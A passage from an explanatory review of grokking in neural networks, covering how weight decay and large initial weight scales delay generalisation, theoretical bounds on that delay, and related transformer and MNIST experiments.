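This can take a long time in the linear model with two weights, because only decay can shrink the second weight. If σ = 3 and decay removes 0.01% of the weight per step, the squared test error takes about 32,000 steps to fall from 5.76 to 0.01, ignoring the slight error that decay causes in the first weight.

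Xu and colleagues proved upper bounds on the time needed to fit the training data and lower bounds on the time needed to generalise. For random Gaussian inputs, the test error cannot fall to ε until at least

ln((m − n)ν² / (8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

steps have passed, where m is the number of weights, n the number of examples, ν the standard deviation of the initial weights and η the learning rate. The bound holds with high probability when the model has enough data and weights and the decay is small enough.

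In the default experiment, with m = 1,000, n = 100, ν = 1, η = 1, λ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 12,000 steps. Multiplying the initial weights by ten raises it to about 35,000. Larger initial weights also slow the fit to the training data, but by much less. The measured times followed the predicted dependence on λ and ν. Two-layer ReLU networks trained to output zero showed similar trends, although the theorem does not cover them.

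Grokking can therefore arise from either of the two ways a large initial scale harms a network. In ridge regression, weight decay removes a random function left over from initialisation. In experiments where Kumar and colleagues subtracted the network's initial output, the network learned features late. A late rise in test accuracy is not enough on its own to tell which of the two occurred.

### Late gains in transformers

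Kur and colleagues measured how much a transformer improves once it has nearly fitted its training data. They trained a one-block transformer to multiply numbers modulo 97, using 4,656 pairs each for training and validation. They varied a multiplier on the model's outputs, with five random seeds at each setting. Smaller multipliers, which favour feature learning, led to larger falls in validation loss near the end of fitting. They expected this from their theory, in which a slight change in norm can determine the test error.

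This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that small multipliers removed grokking, because the two experiments measured different things. Kumar and colleagues measured the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss. Kur and colleagues plotted validation loss against training error, which doesn't show how long each stage takes. A network can improve a great deal as it approaches a full fit without a long delay.

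Weight decay complicates this experiment too. Kur and colleagues adjusted the decay to keep its effect per step constant for multipliers up to 1, but not for larger ones, where decay acted more slowly. They also measured each gain relative to the last recorded validation loss and stopped training after at most 300,000 steps. A network that would have generalised later would appear to have only a small gain.

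### Data size and ordinary initial scales

More training data shortens or removes the delay. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a larger MNIST training set widened the range of weight norms at which the network generalised, so shrinking large initial weights had less benefit. With the full set of film reviews, training and test error changed with the norm in similar ways, and large initial weights could no longer produce grokking by the proposed mechanism.

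The scale at which a delay appears also depends on the task. Standard initial weights produce grokking on modular addition but not on MNIST. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to how much each task depends on learning a representation. A network can classify digits with decent accuracy from raw pixels, but it does no better than guessing on modular addition if it represents the numbers poorly. They suggest that an initial scale suitable for fitting the data with a poor representation is too large once the network has a good one.

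Liu and colleagues had seen no clear sign of grokking in large language models by 2022, and suggested that pretraining might reduce it because a pretrained model doesn't have to learn its representations from scratch. Xu and colleagues cite later reports of grokking in such models, but also Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument that it may appear only in very specific situations. The experiments that enlarged the initial weights used small training sets and weights several times the standard scale, so the long delays before generalization are a poor guide to how long an ordinary image classifier should train.
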